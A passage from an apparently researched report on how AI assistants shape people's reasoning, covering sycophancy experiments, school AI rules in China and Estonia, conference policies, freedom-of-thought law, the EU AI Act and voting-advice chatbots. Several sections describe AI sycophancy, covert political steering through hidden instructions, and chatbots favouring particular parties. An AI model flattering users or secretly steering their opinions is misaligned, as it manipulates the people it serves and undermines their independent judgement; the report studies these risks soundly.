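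Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that talking to an AI brought people's choices closer together. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, including dividing money, forecasting share prices and judging public policies. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before choosing. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer than without AI. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that AI would move these choices further apart.

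Shared information seems to explain part of the convergence. Accuracy improved on tasks with a right answer, and choices converged more when the AI stated more facts or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the convergence. The experiment by Hewitt and colleagues may have had a different result because it covered only policy questions. The two experiments also measured different things. The average choices of two groups can move closer while people within each group spread out.

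Agreement of this kind can help deliberation. If half the residents wrongly believe that the plan includes no affordable homes, correcting them reduces the variety of beliefs and improves the debate. But Conlon and Schwardmann found about as much convergence on subjective tasks as on objective ones, and when a choice depends on people's values, greater agreement does not show that anyone has chosen better.

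### Restoring variety

Changing the request can make AI outputs more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one measure of variety more than tripled. Among answers that could be classified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

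If everyone makes the same request for originality, a new answer can become the common one. When asked for an unusual fruit in an earlier round of Parikh's study, the models answered "durian" 44% of the time. Kim and colleagues asked models for essays as different as possible, and the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. But a typical model still missed about half of the arguments people had made. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments several people had made and 68% of those only one person had made.

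Drawing on a resident's own experience may do more to vary arguments than an instruction to be original. An assistant can ask what the resident has seen, but it must also keep the answer in the draft. Even when models were given a human writer's main argument, tone and background, their supporting arguments were less varied than people's.

### The variety that deliberation needs

Deliberation needs a range of first-hand information, because no single person or AI has seen every part of a town. It also needs people with different priorities to explain them, and people who check uncertain facts against different sources. It does not need variety in spelling, politeness or beliefs about the closing date for comments.

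A single measure of disagreement would not capture all of this. Suppose a town splits evenly over the wood, and each side repeats a single AI-written argument that everyone on that side uses. A yes-or-no poll would show maximum disagreement, but the council would have only two reasons to consider. In another town, most residents might oppose the plan for 20 different reasons, some of which the developer could address. Researchers studying whether AI is harming deliberation should therefore count residents' reasons separately from their verdicts, and record how many of those reasons come from something a resident has seen or experienced.

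## School and university measures that protect independent thinking

Education is the easiest place to require people to do some reasoning themselves, because Mill's objection to paternalism does not cover children, and adults who enrol in a course accept its rules. A school can require pupils to think about a question before they ask an AI assistant, which a council can't require of residents. Schools and universities have tried limiting AI by age, supplying AI tutors that hold back answers, making students work unaided or explain their work, and teaching them to question an AI's answers. Researchers have tested some of these tools but know much less about the policies.

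### Limits by age

China is not a democracy, but its limits on AI in schools are unusually detailed. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) sets different rules for each stage:

- Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generators on their own, though teachers may use them as classroom aids.
- Middle school pupils (grades 7–9) may, to a moderate extent, analyse the logic of what an AI has written.
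- High school pupils (grades 10–12) may do exploratory work that includes how the technology functions.

The ministry also asks pupils of every age not to copy AI answers into homework, use AI in tests or rely on it for creative and personal writing. It asks them to consult good textbooks before turning to AI. Teachers may not leave AI to answer pupils' questions.

China Media Project's *AI Joins China's Primary Schools* (2025) treats the guide, which is not a law or regulation, as more of a statement of intent. Practice already seems looser than the text. In Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026), a sixth-grader in Shenyang describes doing her maths herself and then checking it with Doubao, a popular chatbot. This is a sensible habit, but if she uses the chatbot alone, she appears to be breaking the guide's rule for primary pupils.

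The ministry tightened its demands on 30 November 2026, requiring local authorities to monitor schools regularly for misuse of AI and to include pupils' AI literacy when they assess schools and pupils, according to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026). Neither policy comes with a measurement of its effect on how well pupils reason.

Limits that apply mainly to young children may also miss the pupils whose habits have changed most. In the American homework records, those pupils were in high school. Young children may still need protection, since they know less and so are less able to check an answer. But a policy that relaxes as pupils get older has to protect teenagers in some other way.

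International advice leans towards caution with children. UNESCO's *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023) proposed a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in class. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, concluded in *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026) that the risks of AI to children's education currently outweigh the benefits. This is an overall judgement based on interviews and existing research, not an experimental result.

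Estonia's education minister, Kristina Kallas, says in Politico's *Why Estonia is gambling on AI in schools* (2026) that "if you regulate AI out of school, you're risking significant cognitive decline," because students will use it anyway. A school that bans AI gives up its chance to influence how students use it.

### A tutor for every student

Estonia has acted on this view with AI Leap, a national programme run jointly by the president, the state and private companies. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research (2025) says the programme aims to give students and teachers free access to leading AI tools and the skills to "use them wisely". Eurydice's *AI Leap Initiative to Enhance Learning and Teaching* (2025) describes the original plan to reach about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 and 3,000 teachers from September 2025.

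Teachers started Estonia's AI Leap programme first, and students received access in January 2026, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. They use an application that OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built to support learning instead of offering shortcuts. The programme now covers new tenth-graders, and vocational schools are joining in its second year, as Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports. Younger pupils are not included, although the programme's head, Ivo Visak, acknowledges that they already use AI on a massive scale.

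Results so far mostly measure how many students and teachers use AI. In a 2024 survey cited in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), 90% of upper-secondary students had used AI for learning, while 47% of teachers surveyed ten months later had never used it at work. By spring 2026, 95% of nearly 800 teachers in an AI Leap survey were using it, though these teachers were in the programme's training and so were probably keener than most. AI Leap includes a study of its effectiveness. If that study tests students without the application, it will provide much better evidence about independent thinking than usage figures do.

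Some evidence suggests that purpose-built tutors work better than ordinary chatbots. In trials, tutors that gave hints usually did less harm than open access to AI, though they did not always beat working without it. The European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026) finds that educational tools generally produce better learning than general-purpose ones. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* warns that students can produce better work with a chatbot without learning more, and favours tools with a clear teaching purpose.

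Students can easily leave a tutor that withholds answers and ask ChatGPT instead, and those who mainly want to finish the problem have good reason to do so. Four in ten people aged 16 to 24 in the European Union used generative AI for formal education in 2025, according to the Commission's figures, and schools supplied only some of those tools. Withholding answers works best when students expect to need the skill later, which depends on how the school assesses them.

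A national programme can also fail for practical reasons, as South Korea's AI textbooks did. The country introduced them in March 2025 to adapt exercises to each pupil, starting with subjects such as mathematics and English. Teachers and parents complained about a rushed launch, extra work and more screen time. In August the National Assembly removed the books' status as official textbooks, though schools could still use them as supplementary material. The dispute was about this product and its timetable, so it offers little evidence about whether adaptive teaching weakens or strengthens pupils' reasoning.

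### Work that students must do or explain themselves

An essay written at home used to be reasonable evidence that the student could think about the subject. Supervised tests restore some of that evidence, since the suspicious gain in speed on American placement tests disappeared when students were supervised. But students cannot write a dissertation in an exam hall, so universities also need rules for long pieces of work.

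Fudan University in Shanghai doesn't allow AI to replace essential academic tasks such as defining the topic, analysing the data and forming the conclusions, according to the Shanghai government's *Fudan University sets AI education guidelines* (2026). The rule protects the right tasks, but an examiner can't tell from a finished dissertation who formed its conclusions and has to ask the student to find out.

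Researchers now face the same problem with one another's work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the past two years. AI has since made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The 99-member committee for the 2027 conference worried about being flooded with submissions and about speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC presents its response as a set of experiments.

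Authors submitting to STOC may use AI, but they must disclose substantive use and take responsibility for the paper. Submissions are public and not anonymous, and each author may be named on at most five. Each paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare slides and organise the talk, but a human author must give it.

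The video tests whether an author understands their proof, which a correct paper no longer shows. A reviewer can check every line, perhaps with a computer, without learning whether the author knows why the problem matters or which step was hard. To explain a proof in half an hour, a speaker has to choose which steps to leave out, and someone who doesn't understand the argument is likely to choose badly. The equivalent for a planning comment would be to ask its author which one of six objections they would keep.

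But a recording is a weak form of this test. An author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt to ask what happens if an assumption fails. A live examination would catch more of these cases. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, although they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. That gives authors a reason to prepare, but the conference could also reject a correct and important result because its author explains it badly.

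The effect on understanding is not yet known because authors will not hear the committee's decisions until February 2027. The effect on the number of submissions looks disappointing, since STOC lists 1,665, about twice the usual number and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought reasonable to expect. There might have been more without the five-paper limit.

FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026). Readers can learn from a disclosure which tools an author used, but not whether the author understood the result, because an honest author and a careless one could write the same disclosure.

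### Teaching people to question AI

China's new AI literacy framework makes questioning AI part of the curriculum. According to Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026), the framework has 12 indicators covering values, knowledge, skills and thinking, and independent thinking is one of its stated aims. Officials want schools to assess pupils through practical tasks and have warned against turning the indicators into another exam. Beijing already requires at least eight class hours of AI education a year.

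In a Shenyang classroom visited by Xinhua, the English teacher Lu Yuxiao showed pupils a picture in which an AI image generator had wrongly drawn a character named Kitty as a cat. Children will remember this example, but it could mislead them about what AI mistakes look like. The mistakes that matter to voters are usually plausible, such as a candidate list with one name missing.

Lateral reading, a method used by fact-checkers, deals better with plausible errors. Readers leave a web page to find out what other sources say about it, instead of studying the page for signs of trustworthiness. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg and colleagues (2022) tested six lessons on this method with 499 American high school students. Those who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than students in ordinary classes. The study predates ChatGPT, and a chatbot's answer is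 harder to investigate than a web page because it may blend many sources or name none. A student would have to ask for the source of each important claim and then check it elsewhere.

*Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at which education researchers defined AI competence as knowing when to trust, challenge or override an answer. They added that learners also need the motivation to use this knowledge. The puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave support the point about motivation, since payment and feedback led more people to reject wrong advice without any teaching. A course on AI literacy may therefore achieve more if students sometimes lose marks for AI mistakes they miss, and find out soon afterwards which ones those were.

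The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) concludes from experiments that students learn more when they engage with AI's answers than when they take them at face value. It adds that PISA 2025, an international survey of 15-year-olds, confirms this, though a survey can show only a correlation.

### Discussing questions without a right answer

A student who can spot every false claim about a woodland may still have no idea how much to value the woodland. Schools have older methods for helping students form values and civic judgement, but nearly all the evidence for these methods predates chatbots.

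In the broadest study, *Citizenship and Education in Twenty-eight Countries* (2001), Torney-Purta and colleagues surveyed about 90,000 14-year-olds. Students who felt free to discuss issues openly in class tended to know more about civics and were more likely to expect to vote. This correlation may not be causal, because confident students from political families may both speak up and vote more.

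Kuhn and Crowell's *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking* (2011) gives better evidence about reasoning. Over several years, middle school pupils argued about social issues by computer with classmates who disagreed with them. A comparison group had whole-class discussions and wrote many more essays. Yet the pupils who had argued with opponents later wrote better arguments on new topics, apparently because answering a real opponent taught them something that writing alone did not.

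Competitive debate has also had good results. *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-Going* (Schueler and Larned, 2023) compared Boston students' results before and after they joined a debate team. Reading and writing scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations, with larger gains for students who started out behind. Debaters usually have to argue an assigned side, which is good practice in seeing an opponent's case, but at some point students also need to say what they themselves believe.

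Student assemblies go further by letting pupils make decisions. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg helped set up small American schools where students and teachers made rules together in regular meetings, with one vote each. *Lawrence Kohlberg's Approach to Moral Education* (Power, Higgins and Kohlberg, 1989) found that students at these schools felt more responsible for one another than students in ordinary high schools did. But Kohlberg's students had chosen an unusual school, so some of the difference may have existed before they arrived.

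In a similar effort in Estonia, 950 students in 18 schools discussed how AI affects their learning, their relationships and their sense of the future between March and May 2026, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026). They most often stressed that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates, and they wanted clear agreements about its use. The organisers collected opinions but did not measure how the discussions affected the students.

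These studies measured students' knowledge, argument and sense of responsibility. None measured whether students' values were their own, which may not be measurable. Still, a pupil who has had to defend a view to a classmate who dislikes it has made the kind of choice that Mill thought exercised judgement. An assistant can also supply counterarguments, but it has no personal stake in the decision, whereas a classmate may live next to the wood or need one of the houses.

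### What these measures cost

A ban that applies only at school leaves pupils with unequal help at home, where they can still use whatever their families can afford, whether a paid chatbot or a human tutor. AI Leap has an advantage here because it gives every student in the programme the same application. Students may still not benefit equally from equal access. Viberg and colleagues cite a study of teachers' professional training in which having a choice over how to use AI was most helpful to those already motivated to improve.

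**Disability.** A student who cannot hold a pen or see the page needs technology to do the same thinking as everyone else. The Chinese Ministry of Education allows for this and gives examples such as spoken explanations for visually impaired pupils and sign-language animations for deaf ones. Requiring students to explain their work aloud creates problems for those who stammer or are working in a second language. STOC lets authors ask for exceptions, and a school could accept written answers to unprepared questions. It is useful to distinguish help with access, such as reading a text aloud, from help with judgement, such as choosing the argument, but this is hard to do for students whose disability makes it difficult to organise ideas.

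**Teachers' time.** A ten-minute conversation with each of 30 students takes five hours, so a teacher with five classes would spend 25 hours on one assignment. Questioning six students per class, chosen at random each time, would cut this to five hours. After five assignments, about a third of the students would never have been picked, but all of them would have had to prepare. The University of Tartu's ethics centre, which assessed the risks of AI Leap in 2026 at the programme's request, listed 12 risks, including that the application could leave teachers feeling overworked and tired of change.

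Limits on AI use in homework are hard to enforce because schools cannot see what happens at home and AI-writing detectors make mistakes. China's education ministry tells teachers not to rely too heavily on these detectors. This is a reason to prefer rules that change the task over rules that depend on catching pupils. For example, pupils who know they will be asked about their essay in class have a reason to understand it, even if they didn't write the first draft.

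The same Chinese guide that calls for pupils to think independently also promotes one approved set of values. It requires AI in schools to be "correct in direction" and places the whole effort under Xi Jinping Thought. It also suggests that younger children talk to virtual characters who embody traditional and revolutionary culture. Under this system, pupils could become excellent at spotting a chatbot's errors without ever being free to question their government.

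Democracies face a milder version of this problem. The Tartu assessors warn of "value drift", in which an application controlled by a foreign company passes on values that conflict with the fundamental values of the Estonian state. The concern is fair if those fundamental values are equal rights and free elections. If officials also counted their own position on immigration or housing among them, they would be doing what they fear from the company. The researchers at the workshop also asked whose values should prevail in educational AI, and did not settle the question.

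Since 1976, German civics teachers have worked under the Beutelsbach Consensus. They may not overwhelm pupils with an opinion, they must present as controversial whatever is controversial in politics and scholarship, and they should help pupils work out where their own interests lie. A school could hold its AI tools to the same standard. Teachers would still have to decide what counts as controversial, but they would do so openly.

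### An illustration: seven lessons on one dispute

The following sequence is an invented example that no school has tested. It uses the proposal to clear a wood for houses. Accessibility tools such as text-to-speech remain available throughout.

| Lessons | What students do | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Read a short file on the proposal. Write down a view, the reason that matters most, and what would change their mind | None |
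| 3 | Visit the site, or interview someone the decision would affect | None |
| 4 | Ask an assistant for the strongest case against their view. Check two of its claims elsewhere, and find one thing in the file that it left out | Required |
| 5–6 | Discuss the proposal in groups of people who disagree. Restate an opponent's case until the opponent accepts it as fair | None |
| 7 | Write a final view, then answer one question they have not seen before | None |

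Students write first so that the AI assistant doesn't determine what they write about. The site visit gives each student something to say that isn't in the file or the assistant's answer. By the fourth lesson they have a position for the assistant to argue against, so they can judge whether its arguments are good. The teacher marks students' reasons, their checking and how fairly they restate the case. Marks should not depend on which side students take or whether they change their minds, because students would then learn to fake a change of mind.

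A school might reasonably ask whether this order justifies spending seven lessons on one dispute. It could test this by having half its classes consult the assistant in the first lesson instead of the fourth. A month later, all the students would judge a different dispute without AI. The school could then compare how many distinct reasons each class gave and how well students explained the side they rejected.

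## Laws, company rules and public institutions

Schools may tell pupils to stop using an AI assistant, but a government that tried to manage how adults think would conflict with freedom of thought, one of the strongest protections in human rights law. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, guarantees everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict how people express or act on a belief, for example to protect public safety, but they may never restrict thought itself, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The treaty binds states, not companies, but states must also protect people's rights from violations by others.

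### A right that courts have barely used

Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, made the first attempt within the UN to set out in full what the right covers. Ahmed Shaheed was then the UN's independent expert on freedom of religion or belief. He reports that more than 100 national constitutions recognise freedom of thought, but that courts and UN bodies usually decide cases on other grounds. He proposes that the right has four parts:

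- People do not have to reveal their thoughts.
- Nobody may punish them for their thoughts.
- Nobody may alter their thoughts by impermissible means.
- States must provide an environment in which people can think freely.

AI assistants mainly raise questions about altering people's thoughts and about the environment in which people think. People influence one another all the time, so ordinary persuasion is permissible, but coercion and manipulation are not. To identify manipulation, Shaheed suggests asking whether the person freely consented, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the influence, whether the influencer exploited greater power, and whether there was harm. He leaves open whether harm is essential. On one view, an influence that undermines someone's reasoning can violate the right even if it leads them to a good decision.

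A company that secretly told its assistant to favour a housebuilder would do badly if judged on consent, concealment and power. Sycophancy is harder to judge by these criteria, because the resident chose to use the assistant but didn't choose its tendency to agree with them.

ODIHR's *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes a longer list of factors by the lawyers Susie Alegre and Aaron Shull. It includes how many people a practice reaches, how long it lasts and whether people can realistically refuse it. These additions suit AI assistants, which may influence people slightly but thousands of times. Alegre and Shull want the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, to adopt such a test. The committee published a draft interpretation in April 2026, but it concerns freedom of association,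 as ODIHR's *Note on the Draft CCPR General Comment No. 38* explains.

Freedom of thought is an absolute right, so no public interest can justify interfering with it, and it matters a great deal what the right covers. MediaLaws' *When the brain is the target* applies the right to chatbots and social media, and infers that the law prohibits AI systems that interfere with it. A court that read "interfere" broadly could outlaw a chatbot for making a good argument. Some of the people Shaheed consulted would also count diaries and search histories as thoughts, much as Clark and Chalmers counted Otto's notebook as part of his mind. Police could then never read a suspect's conversations with an AI assistant, even with a warrant. Privacy law already protects such conversations but allows exceptions.

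The legal scholar Nita Farahany wants a new right to cognitive liberty, which she describes in Shah's *Nita Farahany* as self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. Opinio Juris' *When Neurotechnology Erodes Freedom of Thought* (2025) proposes a court order, modelled on habeas corpus, that people could use to challenge interference with their thinking. The order would cover only neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter brain activity, and so would not apply to an ordinary chatbot. A right to cognitive liberty could apply to chatbots, but it would also protect people who want to rely on them. Some of its advocates include a right to alter one's own mind with drugs, and an adult who wants an AI to do their political thinking could claim the same freedom.

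The duty to provide a good environment for thinking could help people whose skills are fading the most, but its content is the least settled. Some experts warned Shaheed that a state could use this duty to justify propaganda or control of the media. He notes that other rights already impose duties that would help. For example, in a case about death penalty statistics in Kyrgyzstan, the Human Rights Committee found a right of access to information held by the state. A resident needs that kind of access to get the drainage report before an assistant can explain it.

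### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. Since that August, companies that break the ban have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
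3. They therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

Secretly steering residents towards a housebuilder's side would probably meet the first condition, but might not meet the second or fourth. In the field experiment on basic income, covert argument barely moved opinions, which is hardly an appreciable impairment of anyone's judgement. Small shifts can still decide a close vote, and the Act counts harm to groups. But a lawyer would have to argue that losing a vote or a planning dispute is significant harm, which would be harder than proving that someone lost their savings.

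The ban does not cover ordinary help that slowly weakens a skill. An assistant can write good planning comments for ten years without deceiving anyone, and each comment may express exactly what its user wanted to say. A user who loses the ability to write one is harmed, but not by being manipulated into a decision.

Accuracy rules alone do not protect people's ability to reason independently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) observes that European data protection regulators treat accuracy as the main remedy for false AI answers. It argues that a more accurate assistant can earn so much trust that people stop checking it. It recommends that developers keep assistants accurate while adding signs of uncertainty and safeguards for users' autonomy. An assistant that was always right would satisfy any accuracy rule but could still leave its users unable to reason without it.

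The Millennium Post opinion piece *Defending minds from algorithms* suggests a separate right to mental integrity that would bind companies as well as states, because existing rules can miss a loss of agency that builds up over time. Courts would find such a right hard to apply, since they would have to work out how much of a person's decline over ten years came from one company's product, when the person had chosen to use it and had probably used several others.

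The ban's practical value is also uncertain. In 2025 ODIHR judged that the AI Act's ability to reduce harm to human rights was still unproven, and countries were still setting up the bodies to enforce it. Even a well-staffed regulator would have to discover a secret instruction before it could enforce the ban.

### A duty to protect how people form opinions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Article 5 requires states to take measures that seek to protect their democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and their "ability to freely form opinions". This duty does not depend on proof of deception or significant harm. A government could cite it to justify making companies disclose steering instructions or paying for teaching in skills that AI help may weaken.

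The convention has a broader scope than the AI Act, which is narrow, but its enforcement is weak compared with the Act's heavy fines. It does not say which measures a government must take. Governments can choose whether to apply its rules directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies by other means, and national security activities are exempt. Governments report on their progress to a conference of the parties, and a resident cannot use the convention to sue a company. It takes effect only after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. The United States and Israel had signed by January 2025, but ODIHR was still urging states to ratify it later that year.

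### Voting advice

Shortly before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority warned people not to ask chatbots how to vote. It had compared four chatbots with the country's established online voting guides. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' top-ranked party was either the Party for Freedom on the right or GreenLeft–Labour on the left. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Some parties, such as the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even when testers entered views that matched those parties' positions. The authority called on developers to prevent people from using their chatbots this way.

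Established voting guides are easier to check than chatbots. In StemWijzer, the best known, voters respond to about 30 statements, and the site compares their answers with the parties'. Whoever picks the statements still influences the result, but anyone can repeat the comparison, which isn't possible with a chatbot's recommendation because the weight it gives each issue is hidden in the model.

The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties do not apply yet. They will probably cover an app sold as a voting adviser, but the developer of a general chatbot can say that it never intended the chatbot to influence votes. Another EU regulation, which has applied since October 2025, requires political advertising to be labelled and to name its sponsor. It would probably apply if a party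 paid for favourable answers from a chatbot, but not if the chatbot favoured the party without payment.

The main drawback of banning chatbots from giving voting advice is that people would lose help they might have used well. British researchers found little evidence that chatbots left voters less informed. Instead of a ban, a chatbot could decline to recommend a party, set out each party's position on the issues the voter raises, and link to a voting guide. It might still leave out a party, so someone would need to test it before each election.

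### Britain's proposed compact

Britain wants countries to agree on a set of AI principles, the "Manchester Compact", during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good purposes. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law.

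The compact responds to the danger that AI systems could improve themselves beyond human control. It does little for independent reasoning, because an assistant can remain under human control while its users stop thinking for themselves. A sycophantic assistant, for example, is in a sense doing what its user wants. The compact's guardrails on disclosure and independent checks could help if countries extended them to political steering. However, the G20 includes governments that censor political debate, so it may be a poor forum for agreeing on how citizens should form opinions.

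### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. Claude's constitution, from January 2026, asks the model to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to program. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. On politics, it compares Claude to a judge or civil servant, who serves people of all views without sharing their own. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, but it should not invent balance where the evidence is clear.

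The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* focus on preventing the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Selective emphasis, omission and refusal to discuss controversial subjects can all count as steering. The assistant should describe significant views fairly and give more weight to those with better support. It may write persuasive political material for a general audience but may not help anyone manipulate the political views of particular people or groups.

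Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for their models would both forbid secretly pushing users towards a political party. Anthropic's rules focus more on whether users keep thinking for themselves, while OpenAI's focus more on access to ideas. Both companies let businesses that build products on the models change some defaults, for example to make a debating tool that argues one side. People who use another company's app can't tell from either set of rules how that app will behave.

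The companies have also tested their models for political balance. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and checked whether the answers were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 89% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed political bias. But most of those answers had nothing to do with politics. If 0.5% were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political answer in 50 was biased.

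AI models graded the answers in both tests, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The tests also measured balance but not how the answers affected people, and a perfectly balanced assistant could still write everyone's comments for them.

### What developers could change

Developers could train a model using how well people later perform without it. They might invite volunteers back after a month, give them a similar task to do alone, and reward the kinds of answers that led to good results. The simulated shop experiment supports the general idea, since ratings given after an outcome produced a more honest chatbot than immediate ratings did, but nobody has shown that it works for civic skills. Such training would be slow and require tracking people over time. A company that adopted it could also lose customers to one whose assistant just writes the comment, so users would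 need a way to choose finished work when they want it.

An assistant could also help people clarify their values instead of giving a verdict. If a resident asked which side is right about the wood, it might ask how many homes would justify losing half of it, and whether the answer would change if the homes were for local families. But questions can also influence people. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, assistants told not to recommend anything still shifted people's stated priorities for a few minutes. To reduce this risk, the assistant could ask residents to list what matters to them before it suggests anything.

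Others want AI to require more effort from users. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose showing users a structured disagreement between AI agents, including a devil's advocate, and leaving users to decide. They argue that explaining a single answer can backfire because people satisfied by a tidy explanation stop checking. They also warn that agents built on similar models may only appear to disagree, and that too much friction could confuse people instead of making them think. To assess current practice, they classified 1,223 research papers and found that 67.3% of those from early 2026 favoured effortless use. This figure measures researchers' priorities, not how friction affects users.

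An earlier experiment did measure that. For *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so training AI systems on user approval would tend to remove such designs. People who enjoy thinking hard also benefited more from the designs, though they may need them least.

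Disclosing steering instructions requires no effort from users. xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions after the chatbot's remarks about South Africa in May 2025, and Anthropic was already publishing those for its consumer apps. Publication makes it riskier to add a secret political instruction, but it does not reveal bias that comes from training or protect users who never read the instructions. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, even telling people directly about the bias afterwards did not undo the shift in their attitudes. The instructions are more useful to journalists and auditors, who can compare versions and test how the model behaves. Companies may object that disclosure exposes trade secrets and helps people get around safety rules.

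### Free speech and state control

Laws that require these changes may conflict with free speech. CAFE's *Cognitive capture* notes that American law protects charismatic speakers, even cult leaders, unless they commit fraud or incite crimes. Facebook once altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to change their emotions, which was troubling but not illegal. The article suggests that courts might treat chatbots differently because free speech assumes that listeners can evaluate what they hear. This argument could be dangerous, because officials who may restrict a speaker whenever listeners seem unable to think clearly can use that power against opponents who are merely persuasive.

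In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, so it took a side in a political dispute, which illustrates the risk of letting a government define neutrality. It also let suppliers meet part of the requirement by disclosing their models' instructions and specifications. This is a better approach because disclosure is equally useful whichever way a model leans. Legislators can reduce the risk further by regulating secrecy and payment instead of opinions. For example, an assistant required to reveal who paid for its advice would still be free to argue for either side.

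### Decisions and debates reserved for people

Institutions can protect independent reasoning without regulating how people use AI at home. EU data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The ruling helps with the problem Sorota describes, in which an official formally decides but always follows the machine's recommendation.

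Putting a person in charge of an AI system does not guarantee effective oversight. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people are often unable to provide the oversight expected of them. A stronger rule would make officials read the file and write down a provisional view before they see the AI's recommendation. If this added half an hour to each of 2,000 planning applications a year, it would take a council 1,000 hours, more than half of one officer's time. The rule could also lead to worse decisions where the AI is more accurate or less biased than officials. Councils could therefore reserve human judgement for trade-offs, such as whether to clear woodland for homes, and automate routine calculations as long as people can appeal.

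Assemblies and legislatures could keep some stages free of AI in a similar way. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law on water meters, and the councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The law may have been good, but the vote shows that a bill can now pass without anyone, even its sponsor, having worked out the text. A council could allow AI drafting but require sponsors to answer questions in committee without AI, much as STOC requires authors to explain their proofs.

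The evidence for AI-free stages is indirect. People in the meal experiment relied less on bad advice when they had to decide first, but they were choosing ingredients, not debating a law. These stages would still have to allow translation and writing aids so that people who need them can take part. Members could memorise an AI's arguments beforehand, but they would at least have to understand them well enough to answer an opponent.

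### Competing models

Using models from several companies could stop one company's bias from shaping every official summary. A council might have two developers' models summarise public comments about a local wood, publish both summaries, and ask an officer to check the comments wherever the summaries differ. This would roughly double the small cost of running the models, but the officer's time would cost more.

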